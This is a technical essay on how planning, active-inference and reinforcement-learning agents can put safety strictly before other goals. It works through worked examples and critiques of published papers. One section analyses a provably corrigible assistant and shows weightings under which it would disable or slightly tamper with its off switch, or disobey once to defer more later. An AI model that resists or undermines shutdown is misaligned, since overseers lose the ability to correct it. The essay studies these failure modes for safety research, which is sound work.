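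Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route has some risk of death, so if the climbers regard death as infinitely costly, every route has an infinite expected cost. Their remedy is to compare plans by the probability of reaching the goal, and to use cost only to break ties, much as an agent does under Safety First. The algorithm first computes the highest achievable probability of success from each state, P\*(s), and discards every action that falls short of it. It then minimises the expected cost of the successful runs. For this second stage, it replaces each transition probability with

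p(s′ | s, a) × P\*(s′) / P\*(s)

which is the probability of moving to s′ given that the agent eventually succeeds. Exact inference conditions on success in a similar way, and this is what makes it too optimistic. In the two-stage algorithm the optimism does no harm, because the agent has already ruled out the actions that would exploit it.

The exact-inference objective does give the two plans different scores. Since an accident contributes zero,

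E[exp(R)] = P(safe) × E[exp(u) | safe]

This is 0.99 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.134 for the careful plan and 0.5 × exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.452 for the fast plan. The fast plan scores much higher, although it is fifty times as likely to kill somebody. An extra £1.9m of profit multiplies the score by about 6.7, so the manager would choose the fast plan even if it were only 15% safe.

If the manager didn't care about profit, u would be the same for both plans and the exact-inference objective would rank them by P(safe), as it should. When profit also matters, the formula multiplies the two criteria together instead of putting safety first, so an extra unit of u always offsets a reduction in P(safe) by a factor of e. If the manager counts profit in tens of millions instead, the scores are about 0.811 and 0.495, and the careful plan wins. It now takes ten times as much profit to offset a reduction in P(safe) by a given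 factor, but a large enough profit still does.

### Only two ranks

Zeros can divide outcomes into forbidden and permitted ones, but no lower probability exists to mark one forbidden outcome as worse than another. If the manager forbids both a fatal accident and a chemical spill, a plan certain to cause a spill ties with one certain to kill somebody. If the manager forbids only the accident, the spill has a finite reward, and enough profit will compensate for it. So zeros cannot express a priority with three levels, such as lives first, the river second and profit third.

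As under Safety First, one death counts the same as ten. This matters most when a disaster is already under way. If a leaking tank is a forbidden state, every plan that starts from it has a probability of zero at the first step, so the agent has no reason to prefer stopping the leak within an hour to letting it run for a year.

### Permitted levels of risk

One response is to assign the zero probabilities to actions instead of outcomes. Prioritized soft Q-decomposition, a learning method for ordered tasks, does this. So do McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. They give each dangerous state x a threshold ψ(x), and an action has probability zero if its chance of leading directly to x is above that threshold. A threshold of 0 bans every action that could lead directly to x, and a threshold of 1 bans nothing.

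McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid where the agent can move in eight directions, but with probability 0.1 it slips and goes in one of the other seven. An absolute ban, with a threshold of zero, would leave the agent no permitted move from a square beside a forbidden one, because even a step directly away has about a 1.4% chance of ending in the forbidden square. They therefore set a lower limit on the threshold, high enough that every state keeps at least one permitted action. The experiment used a threshold of 0.25. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm had recovered the true bans by its fifth step, but its sixth added a false one.

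This makes planning possible again, but it gives up strict priority. An agent allowed a 25% risk gains nothing by taking a 1.4% risk instead, so reward alone decides between them. The limit also applies to each step separately, so an agent that spends fifty steps beside a forbidden square has about an even chance of slipping into it at some point without ever breaking the rule. Because each dangerous state has a single threshold, one place where some risk of entering that state is unavoidable raises the permitted risk everywhere else, including places where the agent could easily avoid it.

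### Small positive floors

A simpler response, which also has a numerical reason behind it, is to replace the zero with a small positive number, f. Da Costa and colleagues compute expected free energy as a sum over outcomes. A forbidden outcome that the plan never leads to should add zero to this sum, but ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates 0 × (log 0 − log 0) as "not a number". This makes the whole sum undefined, even for a safe plan.

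Under the variational objective, a floor of f turns the infinite penalty into a finite one of −log f. This breaks the tie between the manager's plans, and favours the careful plan if f is below about 0.02. But logarithms grow slowly, so even a tiny floor can give a mild penalty. With f = 10⁻¹⁶, the penalty for an accident is about 37 units of reward, equivalent to £37m. The manager would then accept an extra 1% chance of a fatal accident for about £370,000.

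The floor must be far smaller when the plans have similar risks. Suppose the fast plan has a 1.1% chance of an accident instead of 50%. The careful plan, at 1%, wins only if f is below about 10⁻⁸¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 64-bit format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program would have to store the logarithm instead of the probability.

For problems with dead ends, Kolobov and colleagues prove that any finite penalty above a certain threshold gives the same optimal plans as the two-stage method. Below the threshold, the plans can be arbitrarily unsafe. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost does not favor the safe action.

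They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but they found it easy to guess. A penalty of 500, equivalent to a likelihood of about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, gave the right plan in all 21 of their test problems, at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. This is encouraging for an engineer who knows the problem in advance, but less helpful for an agent that may later have to choose between two risks closer together than any in the tests.

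A floor also gives forbidden actions a nonzero probability in a randomised policy. Suppose that at every step an agent chooses between a harmless action with reward 0 and a forbidden one with f = 0.001, and that the two are otherwise identical. The variational policy chooses the forbidden action about once in a thousand steps, so the chance of at least one violation over a thousand steps is 63%, compared with zero if f were exactly 0.

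Under the exact-inference objective, replacing 0 with the floor of 10⁻¹⁶ changes the scores of 0.134 and 0.452 by less than 10⁻¹⁶, so the fast plan still wins.

### Hard and soft goals in active inference

Active inference researchers have to decide how much probability C should give to outcomes that the agent does not want. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared two approaches. With a *hard goal*, C puts most of the probability on one state and gives the others small positive probabilities instead of zero, so it only approximates certainty. With a *soft goal*, C spreads the probability more evenly, according to how many horizontal and vertical steps each state is from the goal.

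They also varied whether the agent had intermediate goals, which they call *goal shaping*. With shaping, each time step has its own C, and together these mark out a route. Without it, every step has the same C, so ideally the agent would be at the final goal from the first step.

The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They had to learn the effects of their moves, which were deterministic. Ten agents of each of the four kinds played 200 episodes each, with five time steps per episode. Four moves with four possible directions make 256 plans, six of which reach the goal.

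| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| With shaping | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Without shaping | At the goal 14.2% of the time | At the goal 15% of the time |

The percentages in the bottom row appear to be shares of time steps. The goal is four moves away, so an agent can be there for at most one in five steps, or 20%. If so, the agents without shaping succeeded in roughly 71% and 75% of episodes. That fits the learning curves, in which at least 60% of these agents reached the goal in most episodes, apart from a sharp drop around episode 50. With ten agents of each kind, the difference between hard and soft goals is too small to mean much.

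Torresan and colleagues also found that agents without shaping often gave failing plans a better expected free energy than successful ones. They attribute this to the divergence between C and the predicted states. An agent that has hardly tried a plan is unsure where it leads, so it spreads its prediction across squares. This prediction diverges less from a sharply peaked C than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

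Suppose C gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. Adding up the divergence over four moves gives:

| Plan | Total divergence |
|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal on the fourth move | 13.9 |
| Known never to reach it | 18.4 |
| Untried, with every square equally likely at each step | 7.6 |

The untried plan looks best because even the successful plan spends three moves on squares that are improbable under C. Torresan and colleagues recommend soft goals to limit this effect. A much harder goal would also work in this example. If each wrong square has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the successful plan scores 55.3 and the untried one 56.7. The agents in the experiment still managed fairly well, since they chose each move by adding the probabilities of all the plans that had it as the next move, instead of following the most probable plan.

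The experiment shows why a modeller would avoid true zeros even for an ordinary goal, but it does not test whether an agent can put safety first, because the grid has no dangerous squares. Without shaping, an agent with a true zero on every square except the goal would give all 256 plans an infinite divergence, because none of them can reach the goal in fewer than four moves. Shaping would fix this for an agent that already knew the effects of its moves, since one plan would match the marked route exactly. An agent that was still learning would give some probability to leaving the route under every plan, so every divergence would again be infinite.

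## Can a limit of ever lower temperatures represent strict priorities?

A probability of zero for accidents gives every risky plan the same score, while a small positive floor lets enough profit outweigh safety. One way between the two is to start with a finite penalty, let it grow without limit, and look at which plan the agent settles on. The inverse temperature β can do this if it multiplies only the first priority:

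p(x) ∝ exp(β r₁(x) + r₂(x))

For the plant manager, x is an outcome, r₁ is minus the number of fatal accidents, and r₂ is the profit in millions of pounds.

### What the probabilities converge to

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let m be the highest value of r₁ among them. Dividing every weight by exp(βm) leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the weight of x becomes

exp(−β(m − r₁(x))) × exp(r₂(x))

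If x has the highest r₁, the first factor is 1 at every β. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero as β grows. In the limit, only the outcomes with the highest r₁ have nonzero probability, and their probabilities are proportional to exp(r₂).

| | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident, £1m | 0.03% | 24.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| No accident, £2m | 0.09% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
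| One accident, £10m | 99.88% | 9.0% | 0.0004% | 0 |

The argument requires a gap between the highest r₁ and the next highest, which a finite set always has. In an endless list of plans with accident rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, no plan is the safest, so the probabilities do not converge to a distribution over the plans.

In the table, safety becomes a strict priority but profit does not, since the outcome with the lower profit keeps 26.9% of the probability. To make profit strict as well, we can multiply it by something that also grows, but more slowly. With three priorities, such as lives first, the river second and profit third, this gives

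p(x) ∝ exp(β² r₁(x) + β r₂(x) + r₃(x))

Suppose one outcome has one death fewer than another but is worse for the river by 10 units. The difference between their exponents is β² − 10β, plus a constant for profit. If profit is the same, the outcome with fewer deaths is more probable for every β above 10. If the numbers of deaths are equal, the β² term vanishes, and the outcome that is better for the river is more probable once β is large enough. Each further priority needs one more power of β. Weights of 2β and β would not be enough, because 3 units of river would then outweigh a death at every temperature.

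The same reasoning applies to risky plans under the variational objective, which averages the exponent. For a finite set of plans, β² E[r₁] + β E[r₂] + E[r₃] ranks them exactly as Hausner's lexicographic expected utility does when β is large enough.

### Reward first, entropy second

Active inference already contains a limit of this kind. Da Costa and colleagues study what happens to the agent's choices when C is proportional to exp(βR) and β goes to infinity. Apart from a constant that is the same for every plan, the expected free energy is

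G = −β E[R] − H[Q]

As β grows, any difference in expected reward eventually outweighs any difference in entropy. In the limit, the agent provably chooses a plan with the highest expected reward and, if several plans have it, the one whose future states have the highest entropy. This is a lexicographic order, although C was not designed to encode one.

Suppose a courier can take a van, a bridge route or a ferry. The van always arrives 0.9 hours late, the bridge route always arrives one hour late, and the ferry is equally likely to arrive on time or two hours late. The ferry and the bridge route have the same expected reward, −1, but the ferry's outcomes have an entropy of 0.69, so the ferry beats the bridge route at every β. The van beats the ferry when 0.1β exceeds 0.69, or when β is above about 6.9.

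Da Costa and colleagues describe this tie-break as keeping the agent's options open, meaning that it commits the agent as little as possible to one sequence of states. That description doesn't fit the ferry well, because the courier can't control whether the ferry runs late. If the agent can't observe the state directly, the tie-break also favours plans that lead to states with less ambiguous observations.

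The plant manager wants profit alone as the second priority, after safety. With C ∝ exp(βr₁ + r₂), the second criterion is E[r₂] + H[Q], so among equally safe plans the manager would give up some profit for less predictable results. With C ∝ exp(β²r₁ + βr₂), profit comes second and entropy third.

A similar order appears in control as inference. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy. If the reference policy picks actions uniformly at random, this objective matches the variational objective up to a constant. For finitely many states and actions, they prove that as the temperature 1/β falls to zero, the best policy converges to the one that departs least from the reference among those with the highest expected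 reward.

This tie-break depends on how many optimal actions will be available later. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one leads to a state where three of four actions are optimal, and the other to a state where only one of four is. If later steps count almost as much as the present one, the limiting policy picks the first action nearly three times as often. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the temperature decoupling gambit. The agent computes the values of its actions at one temperature and acts at a higher one, and the ratio of the lower temperature to the higher goes to zero. In this example, the agent then picks the two actions equally often.

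With infinitely many actions, the limit can miss the best one. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 for exactly ½ and 0 for any other number. A uniform reference policy picks exactly ½ with probability zero, so the regularised agent's expected reward is 0 at every temperature and in the limit. They also warn that outside the finite case the policies may not converge even when the values do. An error in the values that shrinks in proportion to the temperature can still affect the policy, because the policy depends on the values divided by the temperature.

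### Plans that depend on what happens

The lemma of Da Costa and colleagues compares fixed sequences of actions, but a fixed sequence may be a poor plan when there is more than one step. Suppose one of the plant's two valves is faulty. Closing the faulty valve prevents an accident, closing the other causes one, and a gauge shows which valve is faulty. The manager could instead shut the plant down at once, with a 10% risk of an accident.

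Reading the gauge and then closing the correct valve carries no risk, but no fixed sequence describes this plan. "Read the gauge, then close the left valve" and "read the gauge, then close the right valve" each have a 50% chance of an accident, so an agent that compares fixed sequences will shut the plant down.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the zero-temperature limit, the standard active inference scheme maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead but can fail to do so when it plans further. A recursive version called sophisticated inference assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it later reaches. In the same limit, this version coincides with backward induction, which solves a problem from its last step to its first, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. A manager who puts safety first needs the recursive version because a fixed sequence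 of actions does not respond to a gauge, however large β is.

### The limit of the choices and the choice in the limit

As β grows, C itself converges to a distribution that puts all its probability on the best outcomes. Giving the agent this limiting distribution directly can produce a different result.

Take the careful and fast plans again, with accident risks of 1% and 50% and lost profits of £2m and £0.1m. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the loss is the same whether or not there is an accident. With C ∝ exp(βr₁ + r₂), the expected free energies are, apart from a shared constant,

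careful: 0.01β + 2 − 0.06 = 0.01β + 1.94

fast: 0.5β + 0.1 − 0.69 = 0.5β − 0.59

The careful plan is better for every β above about 5.2, so the agent's choice converges to it as β grows. The limiting distribution, however, gives an accident probability zero, and under it the two plans tie. Both scores go to infinity as β grows, and the limiting distribution does not capture that the fast plan's score grows fifty times as quickly. Dividing the scores by β preserves this difference. When C is proportional to exp(βR), G/β tends to the highest possible reward minus the plan's expected reward, which is finite and ranks the plans correctly.

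Da Costa and colleagues prove their lemma for the limit of the choices, but in their introduction they describe an agent whose preferred distribution already puts all its probability on reward-maximising trajectories. That description is correct only if some plan is certain to produce such a trajectory.

They also describe the result as choosing the plan that puts the most probability on the best states, which differs from maximising expected reward. When a breakdown makes the parcel four hours late, the ferry puts more probability on the best outcome than the bridge does, but the bridge has the higher expected reward, so the agent takes the bridge by their own lemma.

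### Lower temperatures under exact inference

The exact-inference objective makes the gloss come true. Dividing it by β puts it back in units of reward, which makes different temperatures comparable:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

Let M be the best reward that a plan can produce, and p the probability of getting it. E[exp(βR)] is at most exp(βM), and it is at least p × exp(βM) because the best outcome alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that the score lies between M + (log p)/β and M. Since log p is fixed, the score converges to M as β grows, however small p is.

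Suppose one plan is certain to bring a reward of 0.9, and another brings 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. (Subtracting 1 from every reward would make the likelihoods proper probabilities without changing the comparison.)

| | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% chance of 1 | 0.017 | 0.540 | 0.954 | 0.995 |

Under exact inference, the agent switches to the gamble at β ≈ 46. Under the variational objective, the gamble has an expected reward of 0.01 at every temperature, which is far too low for the agent to choose it. Levine's warning that exact inference is risk-seeking therefore applies most strongly at low temperatures, where one would hope to find strict priorities.

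The limit is still lexicographic, but in an order that few people would want. With finitely many outcomes, a large enough β ranks any two plans by their probability of the best outcome, then by their probability of the second best, and so on. The manager wants to compare the probability of the worst outcome first.

Increasing the penalty for accidents doesn't help. As the penalty grows, a plan's probability of optimality converges to the value it has when an accident has a likelihood of zero, so the manager still chooses the fast plan, both at large finite penalties and in the limit. Multiplying profit by β as well makes the problem worse. At β = 10, the manager would choose the fast plan even if it were safe only once in a hundred million times.

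What does work is to shrink profit instead. Let an accident have a likelihood of 0 and a safe outcome a likelihood of exp(r₂/β), so that profit matters less and less as β grows. For large β, the probability of optimality is then approximately

P(safe) + P(safe) × E[r₂ | safe] / β

The first term is the chance of safety, and the second breaks ties. Apart from a constant, these are the two utilities that Shakerinava and colleagues derive from their Safety First axiom. The careful plan beats the fast one for every β above about 2.8. But as β grows without bound, so does the temperature for profit, and the limiting likelihood is 1 for every safe outcome, whatever its profit. The manager therefore has to choose a finite β, and the right value depends on the plans.

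### How large a weight is enough?

Under the variational objective, we can calculate exactly how low the temperature must be. Each plan has a first score A and a second score B, both expected values. Ignoring the entropy term, we want a weight w such that wA + B ranks a fixed, finite set of plans lexicographically.

If two plans have different first scores, they differ by at least δ, the smallest gap in the set. The better one gains at least wδ from the first term. It can lose at most D from the second, where D is the range of B from its lowest value to its highest. So the lexicographic order holds for every pair if

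w > D / δ

If the first scores are equal, the first term cancels and B determines the choice. With a range of 10 and a smallest gap of 0.01, any weight above 1,000 is enough. A lower weight may also work, because the smallest gap and the largest loss may not occur in the same pair. For the careful and fast plans, a weight of 3.9 is enough.

With a third score, the second and third together take the place of B. If each score has a range of 10 and a smallest gap of 0.01, weights of 1,002² (about 1,004,000), 1,002 and 1 preserve the order. Each additional score multiplies the largest weight by about 1,000.

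The gaps can be much smaller than this in practice. Suppose an accident happens only if twenty independent safety systems fail at once, each with a probability of one in ten. The accident probability of a plan that runs this risk is 10⁻²⁰ higher than that of a perfectly safe one, so for a range of 10 the bound on the weight is 10²¹. Large weights also magnify mistakes. With a weight of 1,000, overestimating a plan's accident risk by 0.2 percentage points has the same effect as taking £2m off its profit.

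Every finite set of plans has a sufficient weight, but no weight works for every environment. For any w, there could be a plant with one plan that is perfectly safe and earns nothing, and another that earns £1m and has a risk of 1/(2w). The second plan scores 1 − ½ = ½, so the manager takes the risk. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, because Debreu proved that no real-valued score can rank all gambles lexicographically. Even with a fixed set of plans, randomising among them creates gambles whose risks differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and a given w will sometimes rank these wrongly. This does no harm while the original plans remain available, because no mixture scores higher than the best of them.

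### A corrigible agent with weighted priorities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an AI assistant on weights of this kind. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In the simplest version, the assistant has one task and three possible moves: it can wait for a person's approval, disable its off switch and go ahead, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅:

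| Priority | Utility | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deferring to the person | 1 for waiting, −1 for the other two moves |
| 2 | Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 |
| 3 | Telling the truth | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Avoiding side effects | −1 to 0 |
| 5 | Doing the task | −B to B |

Nayebi proves that the assistant always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects if the weights satisfy three inequalities. The one that separates side effects from the task is

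α₄ > (2B / c) × α₅

where c is the smallest penalty above zero that a side effect can have. This is the bound D/δ again, since 2B is the range of the task utility and c is the smallest gap in the utility above it.

Nayebi argues that c exists because the penalty takes only finitely many values. The penalty measures how much an action changes the assistant's expectations about a set of auxiliary goals, and these expectations are averages over its beliefs. The argument therefore holds only if the number of beliefs the assistant can end up with is also finite. This condition is reasonable for one fixed game, but across all games the smallest penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero.

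With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the weights 330, 230, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy all three inequalities. These weights are close together and do not impose a strict order in general. Making the off switch 1% less likely to work lowers the assistant's utility by 2.3 units, while a lie lowers it by 440, so the assistant would rather tamper slightly with the switch than lie, even though the switch has higher priority. The proof still holds because the assistant never faces this choice. It can always wait, which leaves the switch alone, and tell the truth. The plant manager has no such option, because every plan for the plant carries some risk.

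Nayebi also allows the assistant to learn its utilities imperfectly, and bounds the probability that it breaks a rule. If the learned side-effect utility can be wrong by e, its error in the weighted sum grows with α₄, just as the penalty does. The bound for side effects therefore never falls below 4e/c, however large the weights are. With c = 0.01, it guarantees nothing unless e is below 0.0025.

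With many rounds, the assistant adds up its utilities over time, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before. Waiting in one round could lower the rewards in all later rounds. To make waiting worthwhile anyway, Nayebi requires the gain from waiting to exceed the largest possible later loss. Increasing α₁ raises the gain, but it also raises the possible loss, because later rounds include deference terms too. When γ is ½ or more, the loss rises at least as fast as the gain, so no α₁ is large enough. Nayebi acknowledges this and proposes clipping the rewards, which limits their size. Clipping only the task reward can't satisfy the condition, because the deference terms of later rounds are enough to violate it.

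Changing the weight on deference cannot resolve this conflict, because both options fall under the first priority. An assistant that disobeys once so that it can defer more often later is putting total deference first, and it would still disobey under a strict lexicographic order.

The theorem covers a narrower range of γ than Nayebi claims. For c = 1, the largest possible value, he says that suitable weights exist whenever γ is below 1/3. But the gain from avoiding a side effect is less than α₄, and the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the possible later loss is greater than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ). The gain can exceed this loss only if γ is below 1/9. For c = 0.01 the limit is about 0.001, so the guarantee covers only an assistant that gives almost no weight to the next round. The loss in the proof is a worst case, so this doesn't show that assistants with a higher γ would misbehave.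 But these limits undercut Nayebi's suggestion that future versions might widen the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1.

### Ranked lists of distributions

When profits are equal, C makes an outcome with one death more probable than one with ten at every finite β, and the ratio of their probabilities grows without limit as β increases. The limiting distribution loses this order because it assigns both outcomes zero probability.

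A ranked list of distributions can preserve the order. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, call such a list a *lexicographic probability system*. They developed it for game theory, where a player may regard an opponent's move as infinitely unlikely without ruling it out. The agent has one utility function and compares bets by their expected utility under the first distribution. It uses each later distribution only if the bets tie under all the earlier ones.

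Blume and colleagues give the example of a die that can land on a face, an edge or a corner. The agent's first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and its second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The first bet is better if v is even slightly above 1, and the second is better if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the second distribution breaks the tie in favor of the second bet. No value of v makes the agent indifferent, so its preferences violate continuity. To allow this, Blume and colleagues require continuity only among bets that differ in a single state.

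*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), a companion paper by the same three economists, proves that a single ordinary distribution can imitate the list if there are finitely many bets. For the die, we can give the edges a total probability of r, which plays the role of the finite weight, and give the faces the rest. If v is a whole number of cents, any r between zero and about 0.17% reproduces every strict preference between the two bets. If v can be any real number, no positive r does, because the second bet is still better when v is very slightly above 1.

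In the other direction, Blume and colleagues prove that any sequence of distributions over a finite set of states contains a subsequence made up of mixtures of a fixed ranked list, with the weight on each later distribution shrinking to zero relative to the one before. The manager's C already has this form. Its first distribution covers outcomes without an accident, its second those with one death, and its third those with two, and each is proportional to exp(r₂). Conditional on exactly one death, C becomes the second distribution in the limit, so the list still contains preferences for a manager who can no longer prevent an accident.

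The ranked list alone is not enough for active inference, because it leaves out how fast the weights shrink. Suppose a spill has r₁ = −1 and a death has r₁ = −10. Then a 5% chance of a spill adds 0.05β to the expected free energy and a 1% chance of a death adds 0.1β, so for large β the risk of a spill is better. If a death has r₁ = −2 instead, it adds only 0.02β, and the risk of a death is better. In both cases, C ranks no accident first, then a spill, then a death.

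Infinitesimal probabilities can also record the speeds. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern explains that a ranked list of two distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, can be read as the single probability μ₀ + εμ₁, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. He proves that ranked lists and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent when there are finitely many states, in the sense that they rank all bets with real-valued payoffs the same way, and that infinitesimal probabilities are more general when there are infinitely many. This equivalence doesn't cover expected free energy, because expected free energy uses the logarithm of C. If a spill has a probability of about ε, a death could have one of about ε² or ε¹⁰. Either choice gives the same ranking of bets with real-valued payoffs, but the logarithms of the two probabilities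 differ by a factor of five.

This amounts to making β an infinite number, much like the infinite utilities in Herzberg's theory. The expected free energy is then an infinite multiple of the expected loss on the first priority, plus a finite remainder, so it ranks every gamble with safety strictly first. A program can't store an infinite β, but it can store the expected loss and the remainder as two separate numbers and compare the remainders only when the expected losses are tied.

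## How do learning algorithms pursue goals in strict order?

In lexicographic reinforcement learning, an agent learns a separate value for each priority and uses a lower priority only to choose between actions that are tied, or nearly tied, on the higher ones. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early algorithm of this kind in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues generalised it in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proved that their versions converge.

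### One value function per priority

So far, the plant manager has known every risk in advance. A learning agent has to estimate the risks by trial and error. For each priority i, the agent keeps an estimate Q_i(s, a) of the total future reward that follows action a in state s. When it takes a step, receives the reward r_i and lands in state s′, it moves each estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

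Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α (r_i + γ max Q_i(s′, a′))

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the one before. The update is ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum covers only actions that the higher priorities permit in s′. Without this restriction, the profit estimate would include profits from dangerous actions that the agent will never take.

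To choose an action, the agent first finds the best Q₁ and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a *slack*, τ. Among the remaining actions it finds the best Q₂, discards those that fall short by more than τ, and so on down the list. It then picks at random from whatever is left. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the plant's agent has these estimates:

| Action | Safety | River | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
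| Run slowly | −1.0 | −2.0 | 3 |
| Run with filters | −1.2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Run normally | −1.3 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Run fast | −4.0 | −0.5 | 9 |

Safety rules out running fast. The river then rules out running slowly, and profit decides in favour of running normally.

With no slack, the agent would run slowly, because −1.0 is the best safety estimate. Estimates contain errors, so two equally safe actions almost never get the same number. An agent without slack would choose between them based on these errors, and the river and profit would rarely affect its choice. But if running normally really is 0.3 worse for safety, the agent with slack has given up some safety for lower priorities.

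### How small must the slack be?

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the rewards must be bounded, and either γ must be below 1 or every run must eventually end. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed, which also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In a real plant, such an agent would repeatedly cause accidents while it learned. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only that the final policy is safe, not that the agent is safe during learning.

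The fifth condition is that τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, for any priority in any state. Read literally, this excludes every case in which priorities other than safety could matter. If two actions are equally safe, the smallest difference is zero and no positive τ qualifies. If no two actions are equally safe, safety alone determines every choice. The proof works if τ only has to be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference. The same kind of gap determines how large a weight must be when one adds the priorities together, and Skalse and colleagues note that one generally cannot know it beforehand.

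They therefore also prove what happens with a larger slack. In the long run, the agent's total for the first priority falls short of the optimum by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the slack, because Q₁ gives the value of deviating once and acting optimally from then on. Suppose the agent can receive a safety reward of 0.5 at each step or skip it and receive nothing. Skipping once loses 0.5, which is within a slack of 0.5, so the filter permits it. The same is true at every later step. If the lower priorities always favour skipping, the agent loses 0.5 each time, for a discounted total of 50. To cap the total loss at 0.5, the slack would have to be 0.005.

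The same bound applies to the second priority, but there is no bound for the third. In the table, suppose running normally is not an option. A strict agent still runs slowly, for a profit of 3, because that is safer than running with filters, and it never compares the two actions' effects on the river. The agent with slack ignores the small difference in safety and runs with filters, because they are much better for the river. Its profit is 1, but it would make the same choice if the profit were −1,000.

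τ could shrink towards zero during learning, but it has to shrink more slowly than the errors in the estimates, or the agent may discard an action that is really tied for best. Skalse and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that a slow enough decrease will work in practice.

### Weights that change during training

Filtering requires the agent to check every action in turn, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the setting of a valve. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by repeatedly adjusting the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that improves the agent's objective.

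For two priorities with objectives K₁ and K₂, Skalse and colleagues first maximise K₁ to find its best value, k₁. They then maximise K₂ while keeping K₁ above k₁ − τ, where τ is a tolerance. A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, enforces this constraint by acting as a weight on K₁. The weight rises while K₁ is below the threshold and falls towards zero while K₁ is above it.

Doing this one stage at a time can be slow, so the algorithm runs both stages at once, with a learning rate b₁ for the first objective and a much smaller one, b₂, for the second. At each moment, the combined nudge is the one that would improve

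(b₁ + λb₂) K₁ + b₂ K₂

If both priorities have the same discount factor, this is exactly what an ordinary agent would do with a single reward in which safety has b₁/b₂ + λ times the weight of profit. The theorem requires b₂ to shrink faster than b₁, so this weight grows without limit. For example, if b₁ falls as t^(−0.6) and b₂ as t^(−0.9), where t is the number of steps, b₁/b₂ is about 8 after a thousand steps and 63 after a million.

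So the algorithm always follows a scalar reward, but that reward keeps changing. This is the low-temperature limit again, approached gradually over training. Because λ responds to the agent's actual safety losses, nobody has to calculate a sufficient weight in advance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method reaches a local or global lexicographic optimum, up to an approximation error, whenever the underlying algorithm reaches a local or global optimum for a single reward. One step of the proof relies on invexity, which guarantees that the gradient is zero only at an optimum. The proof assumes that a weighted sum of invex objectives is also invex, which is false in general. This error does not affect the result if all the priorities share a discount factor, because the weighted sum is then the expected return for another single reward, and the guarantee for single rewards applies.

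### Carts, grids and a busy junction

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time depends on the number of priorities. They generated 30 random problems per trial, each with 256 or 512 states and four actions. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

They then compared three lexicographic agents with three constrained ones in simulated tasks that had a performance reward and a safety cost. One lexicographic agent filtered actions using a neural network, and the other two used policy gradients. The constrained agents needed limits in advance, such as an average cost of at most 10 in the first task, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. The filtering agent needed a slack, which was 0.1% of the best estimated value in the first task and 5% in the others. They trained each agent ten times on each task.

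In the first task, an agent moves a cart with a pole on it. It gets more reward the higher the pole is and a penalty if the cart leaves a safe region. Among the agents that learned fairly safe behaviour, the filtering agent got the most reward, about as much as agents that ignored safety. However, it sometimes left the safe region, which isn't necessary for a high reward. The gradient agents got less reward but reduced the penalty further, which was the better result because safety had priority.

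The second task was a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction with probability 0.1. The filtering agent was the safest, but it mostly stayed near its starting square and earned no reward. The gradient agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained agents. Strict priority for safety may well require the filtering agent's behaviour. If every route to the goal passes near an unsafe square, a random move could land the agent on one, so staying near the start is safer.

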